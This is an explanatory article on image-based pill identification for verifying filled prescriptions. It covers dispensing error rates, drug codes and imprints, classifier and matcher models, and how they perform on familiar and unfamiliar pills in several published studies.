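# Image-based pill identification in dispensing: errors, unfamiliar inputs and abstention

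## How pharmacies check a filled prescription, and what an image model is asked to do

Image-based pill identification uses a camera and a computer model to work out which medicine a tablet or capsule is. Pharmacies want to use it to check filled prescriptions. Before a prescription leaves the counter, a pharmacist has to confirm that the pills in the container match the label, and a model trained on many thousands of pill photographs can make the same comparison. A container that holds a different drug or strength from the one on its label is a misfill. Misfills are uncommon, but they can injure patients and are expensive for pharmacies. Lester, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, cite an average payout of nearly $125,000 for claims over a wrong drug or dose.

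### From stock bottle to patient

In a typical US pharmacy, a staff member enters the drug, strength and directions into a computer, which prints a label. Someone fetches the stock bottle (the manufacturer's container) and scans the barcodes on the bottle and the label so the software can compare them. The staff member then counts the pills into a vial and sticks the label on. A pharmacist looks into the vial, compares the pills with a reference image (a standard photograph of the correct product, taken under controlled light) and either releases the prescription or sends it back.

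At the mail-order pharmacy that supplied Lester and colleagues with photographs, a robot counts the pills into the vial, applies the label, photographs the open vial from above and caps it. It also weighs the contents and alerts staff if the weight falls outside set limits. The pharmacist then checks the prescription using the photograph. This suits pharmacists who check prescriptions from another site, which 24 states allowed at the time. It also produces the material an image model needs, in this case 432,974 photographs, each with a product code attached.

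A barcode scan confirms only that the right bottle was in someone's hand at the moment of the scan. A technician with two bottles open on the counter can scan one and pour from the other. Automated dispensing has a similar problem. Tan, Huangfu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of RetinaNet, SSD, and YOLO v3 for real-time pill identification*, mention staff loading dispensing machines wrongly and pills falling into them by accident. Evidence on how much scanning helps is mixed. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, cite studies that found a notable drop in medication errors after pharmacies and hospitals adopted it. Lester and colleagues give a counterexample, a 2015 hospital study in which the number of errors stayed the same, but fewer involved the wrong ingredient and more involved the wrong strength or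 quantity. If that pattern is general, the errors that remain after scanning are the hardest to see, since different strengths from one maker often look alike.

An image check also misses mistakes made at data entry, because the label is wrong and the pills match it. Friesner, Scott and colleagues (2011), in *Do remote community telepharmacies have higher medication error rates than traditional community*, collected North Dakota records of the mistakes that staff at 22 pharmacies logged between January 2005 and September 2008. There were 1,633 mistakes in 170,424 prescriptions, about 70% of them from data entry and 24% from filling. While filling, staff picked the wrong drug 115 times and the wrong strength 118 times. A photograph can expose these 233 mistakes because the pills don't match the label. At data entry, staff picked the wrong drug 178 times and the wrong strength 146 times. Only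 someone who checks the original prescription can catch these 324 mistakes. The pharmacist's final check caught about 65% of all the logged mistakes, and 203 reached patients.

### What the error rates count

Published dispensing error rates can differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Most of the difference seems to come from what researchers count as an error and how they look for errors.

Lester and colleagues cite 278 errors in 109,558 prescriptions (0.25%), which they describe as wrong drugs, wrong strengths and wrong labels on the vial. The figure comes from a 2012 study of telepharmacies, where technicians work on site and a pharmacist supervises by video, and of the pharmacies that supervise them. Pharmacy Times' *Rural Telepharmacies Do Not Have Higher Error Rates* (2012) reports 1,526 mistakes of every kind (1.4%) in the same prescriptions, of which 250 reached patients (0.23%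 of prescriptions). The 278 errors must therefore include some that staff caught in time, and they are probably all the mistakes made at the filling stage, caught or not. Friesner and colleagues reported 168 wrong drugs, strengths and labels at that stage at the same remote sites a year earlier, which would leave 110 for the supervising pharmacies.

Measured error rates are higher when observers look for errors. Friesner and colleagues summarize a 2003 study in which observers spent a day in each of 50 US pharmacies, aiming to inspect 100 prescriptions in each for any deviation from the prescriber's order. The observers found an error rate of 1.7%. In another study by the 2003 study's lead researcher, trained shoppers with hidden cameras took prescriptions to 100 chain pharmacies, and 22 of the 100 prescriptions were filled with some deviation. Other sources commonly give rates near 1.5%.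 PowerPak, a continuing education site for pharmacists, uses 1.57% for the United States, and *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 62 studies that found a worldwide rate of 1.6%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 0 to 33%.

Reporting systems give much lower numbers because they include only errors that someone noticed and recorded. Swedish pharmacies must report errors by law, and *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors* gives 14.99 reports per 100,000 items for December 2007, even though the Swedish definition of an error includes wrong advice to the patient. For England and Wales, *Impact of Dispensing Services in an Independent Community Pharmacy* cites four errors and 22 near misses (mistakes that staff caught before the patient got the medicine) per 10,000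 items. *Medication errors in community pharmacies*, a systematic review, found that studies variously divide by prescriptions, items, transactions or patients, and that 18 do not specify a denominator.

None of these rates measures exactly what matters for an image model, which is the share of vials that hold the wrong drug or strength when photographed. The closest is the North Dakota count of 233 such filling mistakes in 170,424 prescriptions, or about 1.4 per thousand. The true share is presumably higher, because staff logged only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

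### The code on the label and the marks on the pill

The National Drug Code (NDC) links a label to a particular physical pill. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule *Revising the National Drug Code Format and Drug Label Barcode Requirements* (2026) describes its three parts. The labeler code identifies the company that makes, repackages or distributes the drug. The product code identifies the ingredient, strength and dosage form of that company's drug. The package code identifies the size and type of package. The NDC currently has ten digits, split 4-4-2, 5-3-2 or 5-4-1, and insurers add a zero to get a uniform eleven. Lester and colleagues dropped the last two of those eleven digits, because package size doesn't affect how a tablet looks, and trained their model on the remaining nine. In their data, 68382-0227 is one company's 200 mg tablet of amiodarone, a heart drug.

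Under the 2026 rule, every NDC that FDA assigns from March 7, 2033 will have twelve digits, split 6-4-2. FDA will keep assigning ten-digit numbers until then, and companies will have until March 2036 to use up old labels, according to the agency's *National Drug Code Format*. The rule will require changes to software that reads the codes, but not to the pills.

A pill's NDC also depends on its appearance. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *What changes require a new NDC?* (2025), a company that changes a drug's size, shape, color or imprint (the letters, digits or symbols on the pill) must propose a new product code. Each combination of labeler and product code should therefore correspond to one appearance. However, identical tablets can have different NDCs, because a repackager can sell another company's tablet under its own labeler code, and no photograph of the tablet can show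 which NDC applies.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Imprinting of Solid Oral Dosage Form Drug Products for Human Use* (2024) requires pills to carry an imprint that, together with size, shape and color, uniquely identifies the ingredients, the strength and the manufacturer or distributor. The same drug at the same strength therefore looks different when a pharmacy changes supplier. The rule encourages letters or numbers but allows a logo. It exempts several groups of products, including medicines a pharmacist compounds for one patient and pills that are technically impossible to imprint. It sets no minimum for how different two imprints must be. Lester and colleagues describe one company's paroxetine, sold as a round blue tablet with M on one side and either N3 (30 mg) or N4 (40 mg) on the other. The two tablets otherwise differ only in size, which is hard to judge in a photograph.

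China had no such requirement when Tan and colleagues wrote in 2021. Hospital pharmacies there take pills out of their packaging to dispense single doses, and staff have to throw away look-alikes they can no longer tell apart. Of the 261 oral medicines the researchers photographed for their dataset, 149 had printing on them. Hospitals also buy drugs through yearly tenders, so a drug's manufacturer, and therefore the pill's appearance, can change each year.

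### Identification and verification

A model can identify or verify the pills in a photograph. Identification means naming the pill without being given an expected answer. Verification, which is the pharmacist's task, means deciding whether the pill is the one on the prescription label. Verification starts with more information because the label supplies the expected NDC.

A system can verify a filled prescription by identifying the pill and approving the vial if the pill's name matches the label. It can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correctly filled prescription, or make a false accept by approving a misfill. Lester and colleagues' model repeatedly mistook the amiodarone tablets for allopurinol, a gout drug. In a vial labeled amiodarone, that mistake causes a false alarm, and a pharmacist spends a minute looking at a good prescription. If someone has put amiodarone into a vial labeled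 allopurinol, the same mistake causes a false accept, and the gout patient may go home with a heart drug. Kim and colleagues, who call a false accept a "miss", argue for systems that lean toward rejecting, because a false alarm causes only a minor disruption.

This makes a headline accuracy figure hard to interpret. Suppose a model names 99% of pills correctly and checks 10,000 vials, of which 20 are misfills. It will raise about 100 false alarms, but the number of false accepts could be anything from 0 to 20, depending on which wrong pills are in those 20 vials. If people mostly confuse pills that look alike, misfills will cluster on pairs that a model also tends to confuse. A test on correctly filled vials measures false alarms well, but it gives only indirect evidence about false accepts, by showing which pills the model mistakes for which others.

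### Two kinds of model

The model in Lester and colleagues' study is a classifier with a fixed list. It is a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers training adjusts until its outputs fit the examples. The researchers took a network called ResNet-18 that had already learned from a large collection of general photographs, and trained it further on the vial images. Its last layer has one output for each of 345 NDCs. For a given photograph, the network computes a score z for every NDC on the list and then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

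p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(345))]

The model returns the NDC with the highest probability. Because the 345 probabilities always add up to 1, it cannot return "none of these." Adding a new product requires adding an output and retraining the model with photographs of that product.

A matcher compares pills by turning each photograph into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Its network is trained to place embeddings of the same pill close together and those of different pills far apart. The pharmacy stores an embedding for every reference image. To identify a pill, the system finds the nearest stored embedding. To verify one, it measures the distance to the reference for the labeled NDC and approves the vial if that distance is below a cutoff. Adding a new product requires only a reference image and no retraining, which helps where suppliers change often. Only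 a test can show whether the network places a pill it has never seen far enough from its look-alikes. Vials are harder to check because reference images generally show a single pill from the front or back, while a vial holds a pile in which pills cover one another. Lester and colleagues considered it impossible to cut single pills out of such a picture.

### Changed photographs, strange inputs and confidence

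Both kinds of model are trained on a particular set of images, and a pharmacy will eventually give them images that differ from that set. This difference is called distribution shift. Lester and colleagues used photographs from only one machine, and warn that performance may drop with other lighting, backgrounds or resolution. A pharmacy that installs a second robot with a different camera would create such a shift, even if the vials held the same tablets.

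An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from the training data, such as a tablet from a new supplier that is not on the model's list. It may not be a pill at all. Lester and colleagues' model got 16 photographs wrong that showed only the plastic bottle. A person would have called those vials empty, but the classifier could only return one of its 345 NDCs.

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its top answer, which may differ from how often the model is right. Agreement between the two is called calibration. When Lester and colleagues' model gave a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, it was right 89% of the time, so it was underconfident in that range. That result comes from photographs of the same pills taken by the same machine, and is weak evidence of how confident the model would be about an unlisted tablet.

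Abstention means the system gives no verdict and passes the case to a person. Tan and colleagues suggest the simplest version for a hospital pharmacy, in which a pharmacist judges any pill for which the model's confidence falls below a set threshold. A system's coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, so a system that hands over 500 of 10,000 vials has a coverage of 95%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and gives the pharmacist more work, and the threshold stops a wrong answer only when the model's confidence in that answer falls below it.

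## Tests on images from the same source as the training data

Researchers usually test a pill model by collecting photographs from one source, setting some aside at random, training the model on the rest and counting how many of the set-aside photographs it identifies correctly. Sachin and Karthikeyan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, reviewed 91 studies of medicine recognition and found little testing on images from other sources or on medicines absent from training. A random split still shows which pills a model confuses when the camera, lighting and list of products stay the same.

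### The 2021 mail-order test

Lester and colleagues divided the 432,974 photographs from the mail-order robot into three sets, keeping roughly the same proportions for each product. They trained ResNet-18 on 70% of the photographs and used another 15% to decide when to stop training, since a network that trains for too long starts to memorize individual photographs. The remaining 15%, 65,274 photographs of 345 products from 73 manufacturers, formed the test set. The model named the right NDC for 99.13% of the test photographs and got 571 wrong.

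The network took the whole image as input. The researchers decided against software that reads printed characters because the lighting was uneven, the pills overlapped and nobody had marked where each pill was. If the network used imprints, it had to recognize them as patterns in the image.

They also trained one network to name only the pill's shape and another only its color. These did worse, at 94.2% for shape and 83.6% for color, although there were only seven shapes and 12 colors to choose from. This is probably because the categories lack clear boundaries. The color names came from a government database, and pink shades into red, whereas every photograph of one company's tablet shows much the same object.

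### Which pills the model got wrong

The researchers checked all 571 wrong answers by eye. They excluded 35 photographs that did not show pills in a vial from above and compared the true pill with the model's answer in the other 536. The counts in the last two rows below were calculated from theirs by subtraction.

| True pill and the pill the model named | Photographs | Share of 536 |
|---|---|---|
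| Same color, shape and manufacturer, with at least one imprint character in common | 101 | 18.8% |
| Same color and shape, different manufacturer, with at least one imprint character in common | 131 | 24.4% |
| Same color and shape, without that overlap in imprint | 128 | 23.9% |
| Different color or shape | 176 | 32.8% |

The model confused pills of the same color and shape in 360 of the errors (67.2%). Many of the remaining 176 errors also involved similar-looking pills, including 53 in which the model confused white capsule shapes with white ovals, pink capsule shapes with red ovals, or brown capsule shapes with gray ovals.

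The error rate varied with a pill's colour and shape. White pills made up about 42% of the photographs in the full collection but 61% of the errors. Capsule-shaped pills made up 16% of the photographs and 32% of the errors, while ovals made up a third of the photographs and 7% of the errors. The model made no mistakes on the 546 test photographs of triangular, hexagonal and trapezoidal pills. There are few other pills to confuse with an unusually shaped one, which supports the researchers' suggestion that manufacturers should make their pills look more varied.

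The 24.4% is weak evidence that similar imprints cause errors between manufacturers, because Lester and colleagues counted two imprints as similar if they shared a single character. Many unrelated pills would meet that criterion by chance, and they don't report how often it happens among pills that the model told apart. Their counts of errors involving look-alikes with overlapping imprints (101 and 131 out of 536) come to 43%, though they describe this as almost half.

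### Two strengths from one manufacturer

The 101 errors within one manufacturer's range matter most for dispensing because they usually confused two strengths of the same drug, and wrong-strength errors seem to still occur with barcode scanning. One such pair was the 30 mg and 40 mg paroxetine tablets, which are marked N3 and N4 on one side and M on the other.

In a vial, some tablets lie with the M facing up, which does not indicate the strength. The others show the N and the digit, often at an angle or partly under another tablet. If ten tablets are visible and each is equally likely to land either way, the chance that all ten show the M is about one in a thousand. The photograph will therefore nearly always include the digit that identifies the strength, but only as one small character on a few tablets. Size is a poor guide to strength because a tablet near the top of the pile is closer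 to the camera and looks larger than the same tablet lower down. A patient who gets the wrong one of these two tablets takes either a quarter less paroxetine than prescribed or a third more.

*CNN-Based Automatic Tablet Classification Using a Vibration-Controlled Bowl Feeder* describes a tablet-sorting system whose accuracy depended on the imprint. Overall accuracy was 88.8%, but the error rate rose to as much as 55% when a tablet lay with its imprint face down or the imprint had worn away. Adding character-recognition software improved accuracy by about 3.6%, though it helps only when the imprint is readable.

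### Amiodarone and allopurinol

In its worst published confusion, the model misidentified amiodarone 200 mg, a heart drug, as allopurinol 100 mg, a gout drug from a different company, in 21 of 31 test photographs (67.7%).

Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues describe the two tablets in more detail in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022). The group, which includes some of the 2021 researchers, published 13,955 vial photographs of 20 products, including these two. Both tablets are round, white and 10 mm wide. The amiodarone is imprinted ZE 65 and the allopurinol MP 71. The imprints share no characters, so a person who can read either one would not confuse the tablets.

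The number of training photographs may explain the mistake. Chen and colleagues' training set has 120 photographs of the amiodarone and 600 of the allopurinol. If a network can make out only a round white tablet of that size and has to choose between the two, it will be right most often by always answering allopurinol, which is correct for 600 of the 720 photographs (83%). Training rewards that answer unless the network learns to use the imprint, and 120 photographs give it few examples to learn from.

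If this explanation is right, the mistake should mostly go one way. It did when Chen and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-9, on the 20 products. The network misidentified amiodarone as allopurinol in 10 of 39 test photographs (25.6%), but allopurinol as amiodarone in only 3 of 200 (1.5%). A deeper network, ResNet-34, made the first mistake once and never made the second. Depth may not be the only reason for the improvement, because ResNet-34 had already been trained on a large collection of general photographs.

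A shortage of training photographs doesn't explain every confusion. ResNet-9 also misidentified trazodone, a drug for sleep, as glipizide, which lowers blood sugar, in 9 of 200 photographs, although trazodone had four times as many training photographs.

### Training a model to avoid the dangerous mistakes

Some confusions are harmless. If a model mixes up two companies' versions of the same drug at the same strength, the patient still gets the right medicine. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to make the network avoid dangerous mistakes in particular. A pharmacist on the team gave four confusions penalties of 8 or 10, and every other error had a penalty of 1.

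The obvious method is to penalize the network during training by its expected cost:

expected cost = Σ c(y, z) × p(z)

Here y is the true product, p(z) is the probability the network gives to product z, and c(y, z) is the penalty for identifying y as z, which is zero for correct answers. But a large network learns its training photographs almost perfectly, so the probability of every wrong answer is then close to zero, and multiplying it by 10 makes hardly any difference. The penalty applies only to training photographs, while the network makes its dangerous mistakes on new ones.

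Chen and colleagues got around this by creating harder training examples. For example, they would slightly alter the pixels in a photograph of amiodarone to raise the network's probability for allopurinol, stopping when the network changed its answer or the alteration reached a set limit. They then trained the network on the altered photograph, still labelled amiodarone. This moves the boundary between the two products away from the amiodarone photographs, so a doubtful tablet is less likely to be identified as allopurinol.

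On the 2,786 test photographs, the ordinary ResNet-34 was 99.61% accurate. It made 11 errors, three of them dangerous, for a total penalty of 36. After the extra training, accuracy stayed about the same, while the penalty averaged 18 over five runs. One dangerous error remained, in which the network misidentified primidone, an epilepsy drug, as furosemide, a diuretic. The method is promising, but it reduced dangerous errors by only two. On the weaker ResNet-9, which had more errors to correct, the penalty fell by about a fifth, and the network still misidentified amiodarone as allopurinol in 21.5% of photographs.

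The misclassification costs also seem to fit a different task from checking a filled vial. Chen and colleagues gave the highest cost to classifying trazodone as glipizide, because a patient who takes glipizide by mistake can have a dangerous drop in blood sugar. But a patient who needs trazodone gets glipizide through the opposite error, a false accept in which the model classifies glipizide in the vial as trazodone. A pharmacy using this method would need to account for this when setting the costs.

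### How a high average can hide a weak product

The 31 amiodarone photographs were about 0.05% of the 2021 test set. If the model had misidentified all of them, its overall accuracy would still have been above 99%. The most common product had 1,817 test photographs, so it counted almost 60 times as much as amiodarone towards overall accuracy.

One remedy is to score each product separately and average the scores, so that every product counts equally. Lester and colleagues did this with precision, the share of photographs identified as a given product that actually show it, and the average was 98.5%. Even so, one product among 345 can lower such an average by at most 0.3 percentage points.

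Precision also counts an error against the product the model named, rather than the one in the photograph. When the model calls amiodarone allopurinol, the precision for allopurinol falls. Amiodarone's own precision can stay at 100%, as long as the few photographs the model does call amiodarone are correct. Recall, the share of a product's photographs that the model names correctly, does account for these errors. For amiodarone, recall was at most 10 out of 31, or 32%.

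The 536 errors involved 115 of the 345 products. Half of those 115 had no more than two errors each, while the worst had 35. The other 230 products had no errors, but many of them had too few test photographs for a reliable estimate of their error rate. Half of all products had 81 photographs or fewer, and at least one had a single photograph. A product with no errors in 81 photographs could still have a true error rate of more than 3%. To know where the model is unreliable, a pharmacy would need the results and the number of photographs for each product.

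### Empty bottles and unusual backgrounds

The researchers removed 35 photographs before sorting the errors. Of these, 19 did not show the inside of a vial from above, and 16 showed only the plastic bottle. All 35 count as errors in the 99.13% accuracy figure, and leaving them out would raise it only to 99.18%. They matter more as examples of out-of-distribution inputs, since the model assigned a drug code to each one.

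The robot's records also gave each of these photographs the code of the drug that should have been in the vial. A random split probably put similar photographs into the training set with drug codes attached, so the network may have learned to treat an empty bottle as a medicine. If the model gave an empty bottle the code on its record, the test counted that as a correct answer. The researchers sorted only the wrong answers, so there may be more than 35 such photographs. At a pharmacy counter, the same answer would match the label, and the system would approve an empty vial.

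Unusual backgrounds were also more common among the misread photographs. Lester and colleagues judged that 44 of the 536 misread photographs (8.2%) had a noticeably different background from the rest, compared with 2 (0.4%) of 536 randomly chosen photographs that the model had named correctly. They suggest the background may have caused the error in one misread photograph of valsartan 320 mg, a blood pressure drug.

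If 0.4% of all the correctly named photographs had an unusual background, there were about 240 of them, compared with 44 among the errors. The model would then have misidentified roughly 15% of the photographs with unusual backgrounds and less than 1% of the others. This estimate depends on just two photographs in the comparison sample, so the true error rate for unusual backgrounds could be anywhere from about 5% to 60%. Even 5% would be several times the rate for the others, and all of these photographs came from the same machine.

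### The later ResNet-34

The Michigan group later trained a ResNet-34 on the same collection for its experiments with pharmacists. This version produces 50 slightly different predictions for each photograph and averages them. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) gives its accuracy as 98.46%, compared with 99.13% for the older and shallower network. The two figures are not directly comparable because the training sets differed in size. According to Kim and colleagues, the later model was trained on 260,119 photographs, about 60% of the collection, compared with 70% for the older network.

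The model's errors were even more concentrated on look-alikes. For an experiment in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) assembled 300 images and deliberately included many of the model's real mistakes, which lowered its accuracy on the set to about 79%. In 93% of the mistakes, the predicted and actual pills had the same color and shape. Only the shape differed in 5%, and only the color in 2%.

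The equivalent figure in 2021 was 67.2%, but the difference may come from how the researchers chose the images. They left out blurry photographs, which removes some of the errors that bad pictures cause, and showed each product no more than twice. The set also included only about 63 mistakes. The 93% applies to the mistakes that pharmacists saw in the experiment, and the model's full set of errors could look different.

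### Three detectors in a Chinese hospital

Tan and colleagues ran a similar test under quite different conditions at a hospital pharmacy in Guangzhou. They photographed single pills on a board, front and back, with a camera at a fixed height. They had 5,131 photographs of 261 products, about 20 each, while the median product in the Michigan collection had 540. Many of the pills had no imprint.

The study compared three detectors, RetinaNet, SSD and YOLO v3. A detector draws a box around each pill in a picture and names the pill. Its precision is the share of its boxes with the right name in the right place, and its recall is the share of pills it finds and names correctly. Mean average precision combines the two by averaging each product's precision over all levels of recall, then averaging the results over all products. The "hard pills" in the table are mostly small tablets without clear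 printing.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Mean average precision | Same, on hard pills | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 65.0% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 79.6% | 17 |
| SSD | 63.7% | 88.9% | 82.7% | 79.0% | 32 |
| YOLO v3 | 69.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 79.0% | 51 |

Tan and colleagues preferred YOLO v3 because it was the fastest and nearly as accurate as the others. For checking medicines, the precision column is more worrying, because around a third of each detector's boxes had the wrong name or the wrong position. The researchers attribute these errors to pills that look alike outside their packaging. Recall was higher than precision, possibly because a detector can draw several boxes around one pill and give it both a right and a wrong name. A pharmacist would then have to choose between the names.

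Even these results may be too favorable. Tan and colleagues made an average of ten versions of each photograph by flipping it, rotating it, adding noise and so on, for a total of 51,310 images. They describe this step before describing the 60/20/20 split into training, validation and test sets. If they worked in that order and split the images at random, almost every test image had another version of the same photograph in the training set. The detectors could then have scored well partly by recognizing photographs from training. Splitting the original photographs first, and altering only the training ones, avoids this problem.

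The two settings differ in too many ways to say why the Michigan model scored so much higher. The hospital had far fewer photographs of each product and more pills without imprints, and its detectors had to locate the pills as well as identify them. The hospital's lower score does show that 99% is not typical of pill recognition, even when the test images come from the same camera as the training images.

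### What a random split from one machine can show

The mail-order test is good evidence that a photograph of a filled vial usually contains enough information to tell 345 products apart. It also suggests the model would raise about 9 false alarms per 1,000 correctly filled vials at that pharmacy, as long as the robot, camera and products stayed the same.

The test can't show how long that accuracy would last. The photographs cover one year, and a random split puts pictures from the same week, and perhaps from the same stock bottle, in both the training and test sets. Training on the first nine months and testing on the last three would have shown whether accuracy drops as lighting and stock change. The model could name only products it had trained on, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a new supplier's tablet.

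Lester and colleagues compare the model's almost perfect precision and recall with an earlier simulation in which pharmacists caught between 88.2% and 94.2% of misfills. This doesn't show that the model would catch more misfills than a pharmacist, because the pharmacists had to notice that a vial was filled incorrectly, while the model had to name the pills in vials that were presumably filled correctly. The study didn't include a set of deliberately misfilled vials.

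The pattern of errors allows a rough estimate of false accepts by a system that approves a vial whenever the model's answer matches the label. If the wrong pill were a random product from the list, and the model spread its errors evenly over the 344 wrong names, the system would approve about one misfill in 40,000. If the wrong pill were amiodarone in a vial labeled allopurinol, the system would approve about two in three of these misfills.

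## Tests on pills absent from the training photographs

Suppose a pharmacy can't get its usual allopurinol and orders the same drug and strength from another company. The new tablet has its own color, shape, imprint and NDC. Staff start dispensing it that day, before anyone has photographed a vial of it.

A classifier with a fixed list can only give a new tablet one of its old codes, so the system raises a false alarm on every vial correctly filled with that tablet. Staff would notice that quickly, but they might not notice a false accept. If someone pours the new tablet into a vial labeled for an older product that looks like it, the classifier may return the older product's code, in which case the system will approve the misfill.

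The pharmacy then has to retrain the classifier or, if it uses a matcher, add a reference image.

### Adding products to a classifier

Retraining from scratch requires labeled photographs of the new tablet and of every old product. Continuing to train the existing network on the new photographs alone takes less work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward and Backward Compatible Framework for Few-shot Class-incremental Pill Recognition*, measured how much accuracy is lost this way. Their network first learned 60 products from Chinese hospitals, using 300 photographs of each. It then learned 40 more in eight rounds of five, using five photographs of each and without access to the earlier photographs.

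Accuracy was 95.0% on the first 60 products and 51.5% on all 100 at the end. A network that kept its 95.0% accuracy on the first 60 and identified none of the other 40 would have scored 57%. After only five new products, accuracy had already fallen to 86.9%, slightly below what such a network would have scored at that point.

The loss of earlier learning is known as catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues reduced it by storing a few embeddings of each old product, along with their average, and blending them to make artificial examples:

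artificial embedding = α × stored embedding + (1 − α) × average embedding

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1. They kept a blend only if the network still assigned it to the right product with enough certainty, and trained on these blends together with the new photographs. They had also included invented products in the network's first training, which left room for later ones. With these changes, accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.6%. On CURE, a public set of more varied pill photographs, it fell from 93.9% to 78.2% as they added 80 products to the original 91.

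A pharmacy that keeps its old photographs can avoid most forgetting by retraining the network on the old and new photographs together. It would still need photographs of the new tablet, and it would have to retest the old products, because retraining can change the network's answers on them.

### The 2016 challenge

Much of the research on matching goes back to a competition that the US National Library of Medicine opened in January 2016. Teams had to match ordinary users' photographs of pills to reference images. *Automatic Detection and Classification of Waste Consumer Medications* (Marami and Royaee, 2020) describes the data as 5,000 user photographs of 1,000 pills, with a reference image of each side of each pill. Eleven teams entered. The winning system had the right pill among its first five answers for 83.1% of queries showing one side and 96.4% of those showing both.

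Marami and Royaee later used the same photographs for an easier test. They trained a network on 80% of the user photographs and tested it on the rest, so the training set included user photographs of nearly every pill in the test. The network's first answer was right 91.2% of the time, but that is little evidence of how well it would identify a new manufacturer's tablet.

They report that the 1,000 pills had only 924 NDCs, because some pills with the same NDC differed in shape, color or imprint. A reference library with one image per NDC would therefore have missed some legitimate versions. Such cases should be rare, because US rules require a new product code when a pill's appearance changes.

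### ePillID

A Microsoft team (Usuyama, Larios Delgado and colleagues, 2020, *ePillID Dataset*) built a harder test from the challenge photographs and Pillbox, the library's public collection of pill images. The team collected reference images of both sides of 4,902 pill types (the abstract of the workshop version gives 4,092), but had user photographs of only 960 types, 3,728 photographs in total. They reserved about a fifth of the 960 types, or roughly 190, for the test and used no user photographs of them in training.

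The researchers compared two ways of using the same kinds of network. In plain classification, the network had an output for each side of every pill type. In metric learning, they also trained the network to match images, and the system ranked the 4,902 types by how closely their reference images matched the user photograph.

The table gives results for ResNet152, a 152-layer network. Compact bilinear pooling is an added step that records which visual features occur at the same place in the picture. This can help separate similar objects. Top-1 precision is the share of queries for which the first answer was right.

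| Method with ResNet152 | Sides shown | Top-1 precision | Mean average precision | Global average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classification, compact bilinear pooling | Both | 52.6% | 69.1% | 41.5% |
| Metric learning, compact bilinear pooling | Both | 92.0% | 95.8% | 81.2% |
| Metric learning, ordinary pooling | Both | 91.9% | 95.7% | 78.6% |
| Metric learning, ordinary pooling | One | 76.4% | 85.3% | 64.6% |

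Plain classification probably did badly because the classifier was trained on only studio pictures of the test pills, but on both studio pictures and user photographs of other pills. A test pill photographed on a kitchen table may therefore have looked more like one of the other pills than like its own studio pictures.

Much of the improvement may come simply from comparing embeddings. The researchers trained a smaller network, ResNet50, with the classification objective alone and then used it as a matcher. Its global average precision was 61.8% on validation pills, compared with 35.2% for the plain ResNet50 classifier on test pills, though the comparison is rough because the pills differ. Adding the matcher's training objectives raised the validation figure to 77.2%.

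The networks that scored 92.0% had access to the reference images of all 4,902 types during training, including those of the test pills. If a pharmacy adds a reference image without retraining, the network must handle a tablet absent from all its training images, and the 92.0% result only partly shows how well it would do so. ePillID does show that a matcher can match a studio picture to a user's photograph of the same pill, which is a large part of that task.

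With only one side visible, the share of wrong first answers rose from 8.1% to 23.6%. Both sides are usually visible in a vial, but on different tablets. To combine them as ePillID does, a system would have to assume that the tablet showing its front and the one showing its back are the same product. If two products have been mixed in the vial, that assumption is wrong and could hide the mistake.

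Usuyama and colleagues also show two test pills that all four of their ResNet152 systems misidentified. One was shiny and looked different under the user's lighting. The other's imprint differed by one character from that of the pill the systems predicted, much like the two strengths of paroxetine marked N3 and N4. The researchers shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves little detail in a single character.

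### Why one cutoff works less well

The two averages in the table measure different things. Mean average precision scores each query separately. With one right answer per query, a query scores 1 if that answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The result of 95.8% means the right pill was usually at or near the top. When the first answer was wrong, the average score was still about 0.47, so the right pill was typically in second or third place.

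Global average precision ranks the matches from all queries in one list, from highest score to lowest. For each correct match, it computes the share of matches that are correct from the top of the list down to that match, then averages those shares. It is high only if correct matches for every pill score above wrong matches for every other pill.

A made-up example with two photographs shows how the measures can differ:

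| Photograph | Score for the right product | Score for its closest look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| White tablet | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Shiny capsule | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The right product comes first both times, so mean average precision is 100%. In the combined list, the order is right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1 at the first correct match and 2/3 at the second, so global average precision is 83%.

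Suppose a pharmacy uses these scores for verification, with one cutoff for all products. The cutoff can be no higher than 0.60 if the system is to approve correctly filled vials of the shiny capsule. But if someone puts the white tablet in a vial labeled for its look-alike, the score is 0.80 and the system approves the misfill. A cutoff of 0.85 would catch that misfill but would also reject every vial of the capsule.

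The drop from 95.8% to 81.2% suggests that this happens with real pills, but it doesn't show how often, because Usuyama and colleagues do not report false accepts and false alarms at any particular cutoff. A pharmacy could set a separate cutoff for each product, but choosing it well would require a number of ordinary photographs of that product, and for a newly arrived tablet the pharmacy has only the reference image.

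### CURE and learning from one example

In *Few-Shot Pill Recognition*, Ling, Pastor and colleagues addressed the same shortage of photographs with a dataset of fewer pills but more varied pictures. Their dataset, CURE, has 8,973 images of 196 pills, taken with three phones and a pill-scanning device, under three kinds of lighting and on six backgrounds. They made the reference images from the best of these photographs by cutting out the pill and placing it on a clean gray background.

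Their system first separates the pill from its background. Three networks then make embeddings from the color image, the surface texture and the outline, while a fourth reads the imprint. The three embedding networks learn from sets of three photographs, two of the same pill and one of a different pill. For each set, the training penalty is:

penalty = max(0, m + distance to same pill − distance to different pill)

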